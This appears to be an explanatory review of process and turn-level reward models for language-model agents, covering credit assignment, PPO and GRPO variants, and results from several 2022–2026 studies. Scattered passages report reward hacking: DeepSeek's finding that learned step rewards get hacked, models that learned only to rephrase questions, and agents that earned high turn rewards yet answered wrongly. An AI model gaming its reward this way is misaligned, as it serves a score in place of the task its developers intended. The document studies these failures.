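# Process-level and turn-level reward models for language-model agents: calibration, generalisation and gaming

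## What is a turn-level reward, and how does it differ from a reward for the final result?

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting on something outside itself. It reads an instruction, writes a response containing an action (a search query, a command, a click on a web page), gets a reply from its environment and responds again, until the task ends. A turn consists of the agent's complete response and the environment's reply to it. Developers often improve agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. Usually the agent gets a single reward at the end of each attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure, which is called an outcome reward. A turn-level reward, or process reward, is a score for one turn, and it can arrive long before the outcome is known.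 A process reward model (PRM) produces these scores.

Suppose an agent has to refund a customer's order in an online shop. At the start its chance of success is 0.40, meaning that about 40 in 100 attempts by the same agent would end in the right refund. In this attempt, the agent issues the right refund in five turns, including a detour. The figures are made up.

| Turn | What the agent does | Chance before | Chance after | Change |
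|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the customer's account | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 2 | Looks up the same account again | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | Enters the wrong order number in the refund form | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 4 | Notices, and enters the right one | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| 5 | Submits the form with the right amount | 0.60 | 1 | +0.40 |

The outcome reward for the whole attempt is 1, which doesn't show that the second turn achieved nothing or that the third nearly made the task fail. Working out which turns caused a success or a failure is the problem of credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, treats process reward models as one way to solve it, by dividing a single final reward among the steps that led to it.

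### Turns and tokens

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, in which the agent takes an action in some state, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent may receive a reward. For a language model, an action can be defined at two levels. In the token-level process, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word) and the state is all the text so far. In the turn-level process, the action is a whole response and the state is the history of the task up to and including the environment's latest reply. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, describes an agent's work as a turn-level process with a token-level process inside every turn. For example, entering the wrong order number is one action at the turn level but may be eighty at the token level, of which only the few that spell out the number are wrong.

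The two processes also differ in how their states change. Within a response, each new state is the old state plus one token. When the response ends, the environment adds a block of text that the agent did not write and could not fully predict. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turn-PPO* that this mixture is bad for any model that must predict the chance of success at every token, because its predictions drift towards an average of two very different kinds of transition. They use the turn as the unit instead. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that with only one turn, the turn-level process becomes a contextual bandit, a problem with one situation, one choice and one payoff, so turn-level credit assignment only arises when there are at least two turns.

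### The quantities behind a score

Write $s_t$ for the state before turn $t$ and $a_t$ for the agent's response in that turn. The policy is the agent seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$. Since the agent writes token by token, this probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens $y_k$ in the response:

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \prod_k \pi(y_k \mid s_t, y_{<k})$$

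A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots, s_T, a_T)$, with $T = 5$ for the refund. A rollout is one run of the policy from a given point to the end of the task, $\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$.

The outcome reward is a number for the whole trajectory, $R(\tau)$, here between 0 and 1. A process reward is a number for one turn, $r_t = r(s_t, a_t)$. A process reward model (PRM) is a function $M_\phi(s_t, a_t)$, with trained parameters $\phi$, that outputs such a number. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates a PRM, which predicts whether a step is good, from a programmed check, which tests it. For example, a line of code that compares the order number on the form with the one in the customer's message is a check, and persuasive wording cannot change its result. A PRM's output is a learned judgement, so it can reflect errors left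 by its training.

What should the PRM predict? A common answer uses value, the expected final reward if a given policy carries on from here. The value of a state is $V$, and the value of taking a particular action in that state is $Q$:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau) \mid s_t], \qquad Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau) \mid s_t, a_t]$$

The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state:

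$$A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi$$

Before turn 3 of the refund, $V$ is 0.50. Entering the wrong order number has a $Q$ of 0.20, so its advantage is −0.30. Choudhury defines a PRM as an estimate of $Q$, with a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) train their PRM on both $Q$ and the advantage. Choudhury's method is also named AgentPRM, but it is a different method.

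The last column of the table gives each turn's advantage as the change in the chance of success. The advantage equals this change if no reward arrives before the end and the action fully determines the environment's reply, and Xi and colleagues assume both. If the shop's server failed at random, a drop from 0.50 to 0.20 might be bad luck, and the advantage would be the average change over the possible replies. When both conditions hold, the advantages add up to the total change in the chance of success, which over these five turns is 0.60, from the initial 0.40 to the final 1.

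All of these numbers depend on the agent's policy. A more careful agent would notice the wrong order number more often, so the same state might be worth 0.45 for that agent instead of 0.20. Calibration is how closely a PRM's output matches the real chance of success.

### How training uses a reward

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which they tried on simulated robots and Atari games. The current policy collects trajectories, while a second network, the critic, learns to estimate $V$. From the rewards and the critic's estimates the algorithm computes an advantage $\hat A_t$ for every action, then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. To keep one batch of data from changing the policy too much, it tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between an action's new and old probability and maximises

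$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good action brings no further gain once its probability has grown by a fifth. A process reward enters through the advantage. PPO first computes a one-step prediction error, $\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ (leaving out discounting), and then adds later errors weighted by powers of $\lambda$, $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The choice of $\lambda$ can change the sign of the advantage. In the refund example, with turns as actions and a perfect critic, the wrong order number gets −0.30 at $\lambda = 0$ but +0.50 at $\lambda = 1$, because the sum then includes the recovery in turns 4 and 5. The average over many attempts at $\lambda = 1$ would also be −0.30, but a single attempt can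 give the wrong sign.

GRPO keeps the clipping and drops the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, gives two reasons: the critic is typically another model of about the policy's size, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward falls only on the last one. GRPO instead samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of its group:

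$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose two of five attempts at the refund succeed. The mean reward is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each failure about −0.82. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so the wrong order number and its correction both get +1.22 in the attempt above. However, four out of five attempts that include that mistake fail, so with enough data its average advantage would be roughly −0.4, and training would discourage it. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with process rewards, in which a PRM scores each step. The algorithm normalises each score against all the step scores in the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards.

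### Where process rewards came from

The idea of rewarding steps in a language model's work developed through research on mathematics problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared supervising the steps (process) with supervising only the final answer (outcome) on grade-school problems. Human annotators read 1,560 of the model's solutions and marked the first major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels. When both approaches used reward models, their final-answer error rates were similar, at 16.6% for outcome supervision and 14.8% for process supervision. The quality of the reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a correct answer, 12.4% of those from the best model trained directly on final answers still had a faulty step,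 compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. Reinforcement learning against an outcome reward model, instead of the raw final answer, lowered the 12.4% figure to 5.5%.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison with a stronger base model, harder problems and far more labels (about 800,000). Choosing among many sampled solutions to each problem, their PRM selected a correct one for 78.2% of a 500-problem test set, clearly more than a model trained on final answers. The two models had different training data, so this result did not isolate the effect of the type of supervision. In a smaller experiment, the team used identical data for both methods, with labels from the large PRM instead of human annotators, and process supervision again did better.

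Human labels at that scale are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided them in *Math-Shepherd* by having a model complete the solution eight times from each step and counting the step as good if any completion reached the right answer. PPO on these step scores raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% for PPO on an outcome reward model. Uesato's annotators judged whether the reasoning so far was right, whereas Math-Shepherd's labels indicate whether the model can still reach the right answer, so producing them requires checking only the final answers.

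### How search uses a process reward model

A PRM can also help without further training of the agent, for example through best-of-N, which samples N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues did this with solutions. Scoring a whole solution or trajectory requires a rule for combining its step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, Wang and colleagues take the lowest, and Xi and colleagues use the last. The choice of rule matters more in the refund example than it seems to in mathematics. If the chances after each turn are the scores, the product is 0.03, the minimum is 0.20 and the last score is 1. The product and minimum are low because of the agent's mistake, even though the agent corrected it.

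Choudhury applies best-of-N at each turn of the task. The agent proposes N responses, and only the one with the highest $Q$ is sent to the environment. With N = 16, this raised one small agent's success rate from 73.9% to 84.3% in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Sampling whole trajectories instead requires N complete attempts at the task, which is harmless in a simulated shop but riskier in one that moves real money.

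Beam search keeps several partial trajectories at once. In each round, it extends each trajectory with M candidate actions, scores the results with the PRM and keeps the best N. Xi and colleagues tested it on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, using a 3-billion-parameter agent and their PRM. The agent's score rose from 61.0 to 76.0 when they increased the search from two trajectories with two extensions each to eight trajectories with eight extensions each. Choudhury considers beam search impractical for agents because nobody can list the possible future states in advance. The disagreement is mostly about environments. Xi and colleagues assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which can be nearly true in a simulator, whereas a live website may not even allow a second try from the same point.

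### What changes with agents

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists uses of PRMs beyond mathematics, including code, robotics and agents. But *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that most research has stayed with formal reasoning, where logic can determine whether a step is correct.

In each turn, an agent chooses an action but does not control the response. Zhang gives the examples of a tool call that times out, a web page that changes between visits, and a user who answers unpredictably. The agent also sees only part of the situation, such as the result of a database query but not the whole database. A sensible action can therefore end badly, and a low value afterwards does not prove that the agent chose wrongly. Attempts are also long. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, with a single reward at the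 end.

Some actions cannot be undone. Li and colleagues test their method on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can never pull them, so one careless push into a corner loses the game. In the refund example, the agent had not yet submitted the form containing the wrong order number. If the agent had sent the money for the wrong order and had no way to recall it, the chance of success would have fallen to 0 and stayed there.

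Other poor actions do almost no harm. Xi and colleagues mention an agent that clicks the wrong button and returns with the browser's back button, and another that must log in before it can comment, and so has to leave the page. The second agent has made no mistake, though it moves away from its goal. Labels that stop at the first error cannot capture these differences. The rule that Uesato's annotators followed would mark turn 3 of the refund as incorrect, along with turn 4, which repairs the damage, and turn 5, which pays the customer.

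## Why reward an agent before the task is finished?

A single reward at the end of a task gives every turn the same credit, regardless of what the turn contributed, and agents almost never earn it on hard tasks. Developers add intermediate rewards to address both problems. In experiments so far, these rewards often help, sometimes a lot, but most of the clear gains come from rewards that a program can check rather than from the predictions of a process reward model (PRM).

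### The same credit for every turn

When an attempt succeeds despite a mistake, as in the refund example, GRPO reinforces the mistake along with everything else. It also penalises good turns in failed attempts. If an agent does everything right until it mistypes the amount in the last turn, every earlier turn gets the same negative advantage as the last one.

These errors average out eventually, but that can take many attempts. Suppose one action leaves the agent with a 0.50 chance of success and another leaves it with 0.40. Going only by final results, the agent would have to try each action about 200 times before the gap reached two standard errors. A gap of 0.02 would take about 5,000 tries of each. An accurate turn-level score would separate the two actions after one try of each.

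Longer tasks make the problem worse. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a success-or-failure reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than for a single response. Zhang did not measure this but inferred it from how the variance of the training signal grows with the number of turns that share one reward. The estimate is consistent with the "echo trap", a failure Zhang cites from earlier work, in which agents that learn only from final rewards settle into repeating themselves. Zhang thinks GRPO works reasonably well for single-response reasoning because such responses contain few critical decisions.

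### When almost every attempt fails

GRPO learns from differences within a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent succeeds 2% of the time and each group has eight attempts. The chance that a group contains no success is

$$(1-p)^G = 0.98^8 \approx 0.85$$

If an agent succeeds on 2% of its attempts at a task, about 85% of groups of eight attempts will contain no successes. Every reward and every advantage in those groups is 0, so the agent learns nothing about the task from them. Larger groups reduce this share slowly, to 72% with 16 attempts and 27% with 64, which takes eight times the compute. Very easy tasks waste attempts in the same way, since an agent that succeeds 98% of the time will get eight successes, and so eight identical rewards, in 85% of groups.

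In nearly all of the other 15% of groups, exactly one attempt succeeds. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, while each failure gets −0.38. Training therefore strongly reinforces everything the agent did in that one lucky attempt, including its mistakes.

This arithmetic applies only to GRPO. PPO compares an attempt's reward with its critic's prediction, so a failure is still informative if the critic predicted a higher reward. But if the agent hardly ever succeeds, the critic also has few successes to learn from.

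An intermediate reward lets an agent learn from a group of failed attempts. Suppose all eight attempts at the refund fail, but three of them find the customer's account and earn 0.1 for it. The rewards now differ, so GRPO can reinforce those three attempts. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, each of the three gets an advantage of +1.29, exactly what it would have got if those three had completed the refund. In a group without successes, even a small reward therefore reinforces finding the account as strongly as a full reward would reinforce issuing the refund.

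### Turn rewards for a search agent

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of turn-level rewards. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, they trained models to answer questions with a Wikipedia search tool. An earlier version, *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design*, appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

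One experiment compared three reward schemes. With outcome-only rewards, the agent gets no reward for its searches. With merged rewards, it also gets rewards for good searches, but the algorithm adds them to the final reward and gives the total at the end. With per-turn rewards, the algorithm assigns each reward to the turn that produced it. If the rewards are otherwise the same, comparing the merged and per-turn schemes isolates the effect of which turn gets the reward.

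The GRPO experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and exactly two turns, a search and then an answer. A valid tool call earned up to 0.2 and a search that found the answer up to 0.5. A correct final answer earned 1, with up to 0.2 more for formatting. Ordinary GRPO can handle outcome-only and merged rewards, but it has no way to treat turns differently, so the team wrote a multi-turn version, MT-GRPO. It normalises the rewards of each turn separately, giving an intermediate advantage $A^I_l$ for turn $l$, and normalises the outcome rewards to give $A^O$. In a task of $K$ turns, the credit for turn $k$ is

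$$A_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1}\alpha^{\,l-k}A^I_l + \alpha^{K-k}A^O$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later results count. A turn gets credit for its own reward and for what follows, but not for what came before it.

The table shows the difference for four made-up attempts at one question, using the study's reward sizes, $\alpha = 1$, and no formatting reward.

| Attempt | Search reward | Answer reward | Merged: credit for both turns | MT-GRPO: credit for search | MT-GRPO: credit for answer |
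|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | +1.63 | +2.73 | +1.73 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | −0.82 | −1.58 | −0.58 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | −0.82 | −1.58 | −0.58 |

In attempt B, the agent found the right information but then gave a wrong answer. The merged scheme gives both turns 0, so the agent learns nothing from the attempt. MT-GRPO encourages the search and discourages the answer.

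The study went on to test PPO, both on longer searches and on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These are the shares of questions answered exactly right, or of puzzles solved:

| Task and algorithm | Outcome only | Merged | Per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-turn search, GRPO | 0% | 33.5% | 50.1% |
| Search with up to four turns, PPO | 43.2% | 41.9% | 44.7% |
| Sokoban, PPO | 38.3% | 50.8% | 65.6% |

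The 0% is weaker evidence against outcome-only training than it seems, because MT-GRPO was compared with a run that had collapsed. The untrained model got 4.7% right, so outcome-only training made the agent worse, and by the end it earned nothing for tool calls either. Outcome-only GRPO can work for this sort of task. A version of Search-R1, a publicly available search agent, was trained this way and answered 56.0% of questions from the same dataset when Wei and colleagues tested it with a different set-up and up to four turns.

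The rise from 33.5% to 50.1% is more informative, since both agents learned to call the tool every time. Their searches were also about equally good. Out of a possible 0.5, the average search reward was 0.37 for the merged scheme and 0.39 for MT-GRPO. Most of the improvement must therefore have come in the answering turn. The worked example suggests the same, because under MT-GRPO a good search no longer makes up for a bad answer. MT-GRPO's results also varied less across its ten runs, although its agent briefly stopped using the search tool around step 230.

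Unfortunately MT-GRPO is hard to use on anything longer. To compare actions fairly, it has to sample a whole group from every state it reaches, which takes $G^{K-1}$ trajectories. Two turns need no more than ordinary GRPO does, but the five-turn refund with groups of eight would need $8^4 = 4{,}096$. All the attempts in a group must also have the same number of turns, whereas a real agent may need one search for an easy question and four for a hard one. (A cheaper approach compares actions only where several attempts happen to reach the same state.)

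### The same idea with PPO

PPO avoids this problem because its critic supplies the comparison. The multi-turn version, MT-PPO, assigns each intermediate reward to the last token of its turn and the outcome reward to the last token of the trajectory. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

For the longer search task, a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each turn. It saw the correct answer and followed a scoring rubric:

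- correct format earned 0.1, and incorrect format lost 0.2
- information that helped towards the answer earned 0.3
- every search so far, including the current one, cost 0.1.

A useful and well-formatted first search therefore scored 0.3, an equally useful second search 0.2, and a useless second search −0.1. Without the search penalty, the number of turns became erratic, and when the team tripled the penalty, accuracy fell.

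The gain in accuracy over outcome-only PPO was small, averaging 1.5 percentage points over seven sets of questions. The paper's figure of about 3.5% is a relative gain. The paper also gives the merged scheme's average as 42.9%, but the seven results it lists average 41.9%. The largest gain, from 38.2% to 42.4%, was on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several pages. Some of the improvement may come from better formatting. MT-PPO followed the required format 99.9% of the time, compared with 89.5% for outcome-only PPO, and a correct answer in the wrong format can count as wrong.

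The comparison also wasn't controlled, because the outcome-only result comes from the public Search-R1 model and the merged result comes from an earlier paper that used different search rewards. The evidence on stability is better, since Wei and colleagues ran the training five times for each scheme. MT-PPO learned faster over the first 100 steps and kept improving, while the other two schemes fluctuated and sometimes got worse, especially on HotpotQA, another set of questions that require information from more than one page.

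PPO benefited most in Sokoban. Adding the extra rewards at the end raised the success rate by 12.5 points, and giving them at the right turns added another 14.8. The rewards were crude. The agent got 10 for solving the puzzle, 1 for each box on a target, 0.5 for a correctly structured response and −0.1 for each step without a solution. Each puzzle had only one box, so putting it on the target solved the puzzle. Before then, the only rewards were for formatting and speed, and neither shows whether a particular push was wise. It is a little surprising that they helped so much, but the correct structure included a description of the board, which may have improved the agent's choices.

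Turn-level rewards can make an agent worse when the training method loses the connection between a turn and the final result. One variant split each trajectory into turns and trained on each turn as a separate task. It scored 29.3% on the search questions with per-turn rewards, compared with 33.5% with outcome rewards. Its agents often earned high turn rewards and then answered wrongly.

### Turn-level credit from the final reward alone

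Credit assignment can improve without extra rewards. Turn-PPO, a method from Li and colleagues, rewards the agent only for results, and its critic learns to predict the final reward from the state at the start of each turn. If the prediction drops from 0.50 to 0.20 after the agent enters the wrong order number, that drop can serve as negative credit for the turn.

Turn-PPO was compared with GRPO and token-level PPO on WebShop and Sokoban, using models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. GRPO training crashed in three of five settings, including both Sokoban ones. Removing the standard deviation from the formula or the penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent the crashes, and using more questions with fewer attempts at each only delayed them. PPO with an ordinary token-level critic finished training in all five settings. On WebShop, Turn-PPO's average reward was 0.01 to 0.03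 higher than token-level PPO's. On Sokoban, it was 2.29 compared with 1.93 for the 3-billion-parameter model, and 3.74 compared with 2.90 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Li and colleagues attribute the crashes to GRPO's uniform credit and noisy estimates, which they think cause the agent to overtrain on easy turns. The experiments don't separate these two causes, but they do show that a token-level critic was enough to stop the crashes. Moving the critic to the turn level brought a smaller additional benefit.

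Turn-level prediction also makes discounting practical. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, a reward five turns away keeps 95% of its value. If the same factor is applied per token, a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps about 0.004%. Token-level PPO therefore had to leave discounting off, whereas Turn-PPO worked best with slight discounting.

Errors in a critic are also less risky than errors in a process reward. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, a critic that misjudges a state makes training noisier but does not change, on average, which actions training favours. A process reward is part of what the agent is trained to maximise, so an error in it can teach the wrong behaviour however much data there is.

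### Process against outcome rewards for retrieval

*Process vs. Outcome Reward* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of supervision for agents that look up documents before answering. Its method, ReasonRAG, used GPT-4o to explore many ways of answering each question. ReasonRAG scored each step by completing the answer several times from that step and averaging the accuracy of the results, with a deduction for long routes. This gave about 13,000 pairs of a better and a worse step, from about 4,600 questions. It then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

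| Training | Exact answers, average of five test sets |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| Imitating the better steps | 23.9% |
| Outcome rewards, 5,000 questions | 21.3% |
| Outcome rewards, 10,000 questions | 32.0% |
| Process preferences, about 5,000 questions | 34.5% |

With the same number of questions, the process method was 13 points ahead, but the agents differed in more than their rewards. The process-trained agent learned from GPT-4o's work through DPO, while the outcome-trained agents learned from their own attempts through reinforcement learning. Copying GPT-4o cannot explain the whole gap, since imitating its better steps gained only 1.9 points. DPO may still explain part of it. The natural control would have been DPO on pairs chosen only by their final answers, but the study did not include it.

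The outcome-trained agent also improved by more than 10 points when the number of questions doubled. This suggests that process supervision reduces the number of training questions needed, but may not produce a much better agent in the end. Zhang and colleagues report that ReasonRAG also needed less computing time for training, but using GPT-4o to search for good and bad steps takes additional computation.

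### DeepSeek's case against process reward models

The best-known argument on the other side comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released a reasoning model whose report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. The report gives three reasons:

- in general reasoning it is hard to define what a step is
- it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale
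- a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

The paper accepted that PRMs are good at picking the best of several responses and at guiding a search, but reported that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation. It added that this failure did not prove that the approach could not work.

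DeepSeek had a strong alternative for mathematics and programming, where simple rules checked the answer and the format. These rewards and GRPO raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained only by reinforcement learning, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Sparse rewards were much less of a problem here than in the 2% example because the model started with a much higher success rate. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each question. If every question had a 15.6% chance of success, only about 7% of groups would contain no correct answer, though the real figure depends on how difficulty varies between questions.

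These objections apply only partly to agents. Defining a step is much less of a problem, because each reply from the environment marks the end of a turn. Judging whether a turn was good is still hard. Of the 42 papers that Zhang audited in detail, 32 had some mechanism for coping with weak checks on intermediate steps, more than for any other problem in the audit. The objection about reward hacking applies to any learned score. DeepSeek also acted on this concern outside mathematics, using learned rewards for general helpfulness only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because it had found that longer use could lead to hacking.

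*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defends DeepSeek's choice more broadly, arguing that PRMs are unnecessary wherever the final answer can be checked, and that models might never learn to correct themselves if a reward controlled every step. Both points seem too strong for agents. Checking the result makes the final reward accurate but doesn't make success more common, and an agent may succeed at a long, checkable task only once in 50 attempts. Whether rewarding each step discourages self-correction depends on the reward. If turns earn the change in the chance of success, noticing the wrong order number in the refund example earns +0.40. A rule that marks everything after the first mistake as wrong would discourage the agent from fixing it.

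Outcome rewards remain common in agent research. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), early search agents such as Search-R1 and ReSearch used only answer-matching and format rewards, which work well for general tasks but are often too sparse for long searches. In 2026, Wei and colleagues wrote that most earlier work relied on rewards for whole trajectories. Interest in alternatives has grown quickly, and Zhang counts 31 new credit-assignment methods wholly or partly for agents between January 2024 and July 2026.

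The implications for the largest models are less clear. DeepSeek's decision is nearly two years old and concerned reasoning in a single response, so it is weak evidence about how leading developers train agents now. The agent experiments above used models of at most 7 billion parameters. A stronger agent succeeds more often and so wastes fewer groups, which weakens the case for intermediate rewards on any given task. But developers also give stronger agents longer and harder tasks, where the case may be just as strong.

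### Checked rewards and predicted rewards

Much of the evidence for intermediate rewards comes from experiments that rewarded things a program can check without predicting anything, so it is not evidence for PRMs. In the two-turn search experiment, the rewards depended on whether a tool call worked and whether the search found the answer. In Sokoban, they depended on the state of the game and the format of the response.

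The judge in the longer search task is an intermediate case. Wei and colleagues call it a PRM, and it is a language model that can make mistakes. But it was given the correct answer, and a program could have checked two of the three parts of its rubric, the format and the number of searches. A typical PRM has the much harder job of deciding whether a search was useful without knowing the answer. ReasonRAG's scores also depended on known answers, because the method compared every completed attempt with the correct answer.

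The same study includes one result for a method that scores each turn with a trained reward model. This method, PPR, averaged 39.3% on the search questions, compared with 43.2% for outcome-only PPO. The PPR figure comes from its own paper, so differences in the set-up could explain the gap. Evidence from mathematics is more favourable, as Math-Shepherd's learned step scores gave better results with PPO than a learned outcome reward did. Zhang recommends treating the scores of PRMs and judges as stand-ins for a turn's real contribution until they have been tested against what happens when the agent continues from that point or takes a different action.

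Checked rewards also have limits, because a program can check only what its author thought to specify. For example, the study's retrieval metric passes any search whose results contain an accepted answer, even if the page mentions the right name in an unrelated context. In the refund example, a program can check the order number, but it would be harder to write one that checks whether a second account lookup wasted a turn or was a sensible precaution, since that depends on what the agent would otherwise have done next.

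## What should the score of a turn measure?

A high score for a turn can mean that the turn was correct, that success is now likely, or that the turn made success more likely. A PRM can therefore target correctness, value or progress. An obvious mistake scores low on all three, but redundant and corrective turns score differently depending on the target. These differences become serious when a training algorithm adds up the scores of a whole attempt.

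Here are the scores for the refund example:

| Turn | Correctness | Value after the turn | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the account | 1 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 2. Looks it up again | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3. Enters the wrong order number | 0 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 4. Corrects the number | 1 | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| 5. Submits the form | 1 | 1 | +0.40 |
| Total | 4 | 2.80 | +0.60 |

The correctness column judges each turn by itself, unlike the first-mistake rule that Uesato's annotators followed.

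Turn 2 best shows how the measures differ. It contains no errors, so it gets full marks for correctness. Its value is 0.50, the same as turn 1's, because value describes the agent's situation after the turn, including what earlier turns contributed. Only the progress score shows that the second lookup achieved nothing.

The advantage of scoring correctness is that a wrong order number is wrong whichever agent enters it. But correctness gives four of the five turns the same score, so it can't distinguish a decisive turn from an idle one. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) also argue that it is the wrong goal, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the right answer.

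Value and progress always rank responses from the same state in the same order, because progress is each response's value minus the same number. Choudhury tested a related choice in ALFWorld by training one PRM to predict values and another only to rank pairs of actions taken from the same state. Agents trained with the two PRMs did about equally well. However, the ranking method had less data because it had to discard every state the agent had visited only once, so the test may understate its merits.

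### The same turn is worth more to a stronger agent

Value depends on the policy that carries on, and a simple way to make a policy stronger is to give it more tries. Suppose the agent could try K times from the same point, with a perfect checker to pick out a success. If one try succeeds with probability $Q$, the chance that at least one of K independent tries succeeds is

$$Q_K = 1-(1-Q)^K$$

After the wrong order number, the refund agent's chance is 0.20 with one try, 0.59 with four and 0.999 with 32. The progress scores change as well:

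| Turn | One try | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | +0.07 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.001 |
| 4 | +0.40 | +0.38 | +0.001 |
| 5 | +0.40 | +0.03 | 0.000 |

All of these columns are right, because a score has no single true target until the developer decides whose chances of success it should predict. With 32 tries, an agent can recover from almost any mistake, so the scores hardly distinguish a good turn from a bad one. A very weak agent fails whatever the last turn was, so its progress scores are also close to 0. Extra tries help separate good turns from bad ones for a weak agent. If two actions leave it with chances of 0.02 and 0.04, four tries widen the gap from 0.02 to 0.07.

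The same turn can also deserve a positive score for one agent and a negative score for another. For example, writing a script to issue the refund might raise a strong programmer's chance of success from 0.70 to 0.90 but lower a weak one's from 0.40 to 0.10.

### The case for progress

Setlur and colleagues score each step of a mathematical solution by how much it changes a policy's chance of success. They call this policy the "prover", and they train a model to predict the scores.

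Their first argument comes from beam search. Suppose there is room to keep only one of two partial solutions. The latest step took one from 0.60 to 0.55 and the other from 0.30 to 0.50. A search that ranks by value keeps the first, although its last step did harm, and drops the one that just improved by 0.20. (The changes are from the paper's example, but the starting values are made up.)

This isn't obviously a mistake. If the model had to finish the solution without further search, 0.55 would be the better bet. The case for the other solution is that the search will continue, and a small beam that always keeps the highest values can fill up with variations on one approach. Progress alone would also be a poor guide, since it treats a rise from 0.02 to 0.22 like a rise from 0.60 to 0.80. Setlur and colleagues therefore rank by a mixture,

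$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)+\alpha A^\mu(s_t,a_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the model doing the work and $\mu$ is the prover. With $\alpha = 0.5$, and the same policy in both roles, the two solutions score 0.525 and 0.60, so the search keeps the second.

The argument for scoring progress instead of value is stronger for training. A capable prover is as likely to solve a problem after a model restates the question as before, so a restatement gets a high score if it is scored by value, the prover's chance of success. It gets 0 if it is scored by progress, the change in that chance. When Setlur and colleagues used such values as rewards, they got models that only rephrased the question and never solved it.

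Adding the model's own progress to the outcome reward would not change, on average, what the model learns. The $V^\pi$ in the advantage is the same for every action in a state, so it drops out of the average update and leaves the ordinary outcome update multiplied by $1+\alpha$. This result assumes exact values. With a limited number of attempts, accurate progress scores could still make training less noisy, which is a large part of their appeal for long tasks.

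Changing the prover can change the direction of learning. Setlur and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much one update improves the model. The bound is higher when the prover's progress scores vary more across the model's actions, and lower when those scores conflict with the model's own advantages. A useful prover therefore separates the model's good steps from its bad ones without conflicting too often with the model's own advantages, and it need not be better at the task than the model.

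They illustrated this with a toy problem in which a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. The network reached 100% accuracy in 350 training iterations with exact scores from a moderately strong prover, while outcome rewards alone were ineffective. Much weaker or much stronger provers did not help.

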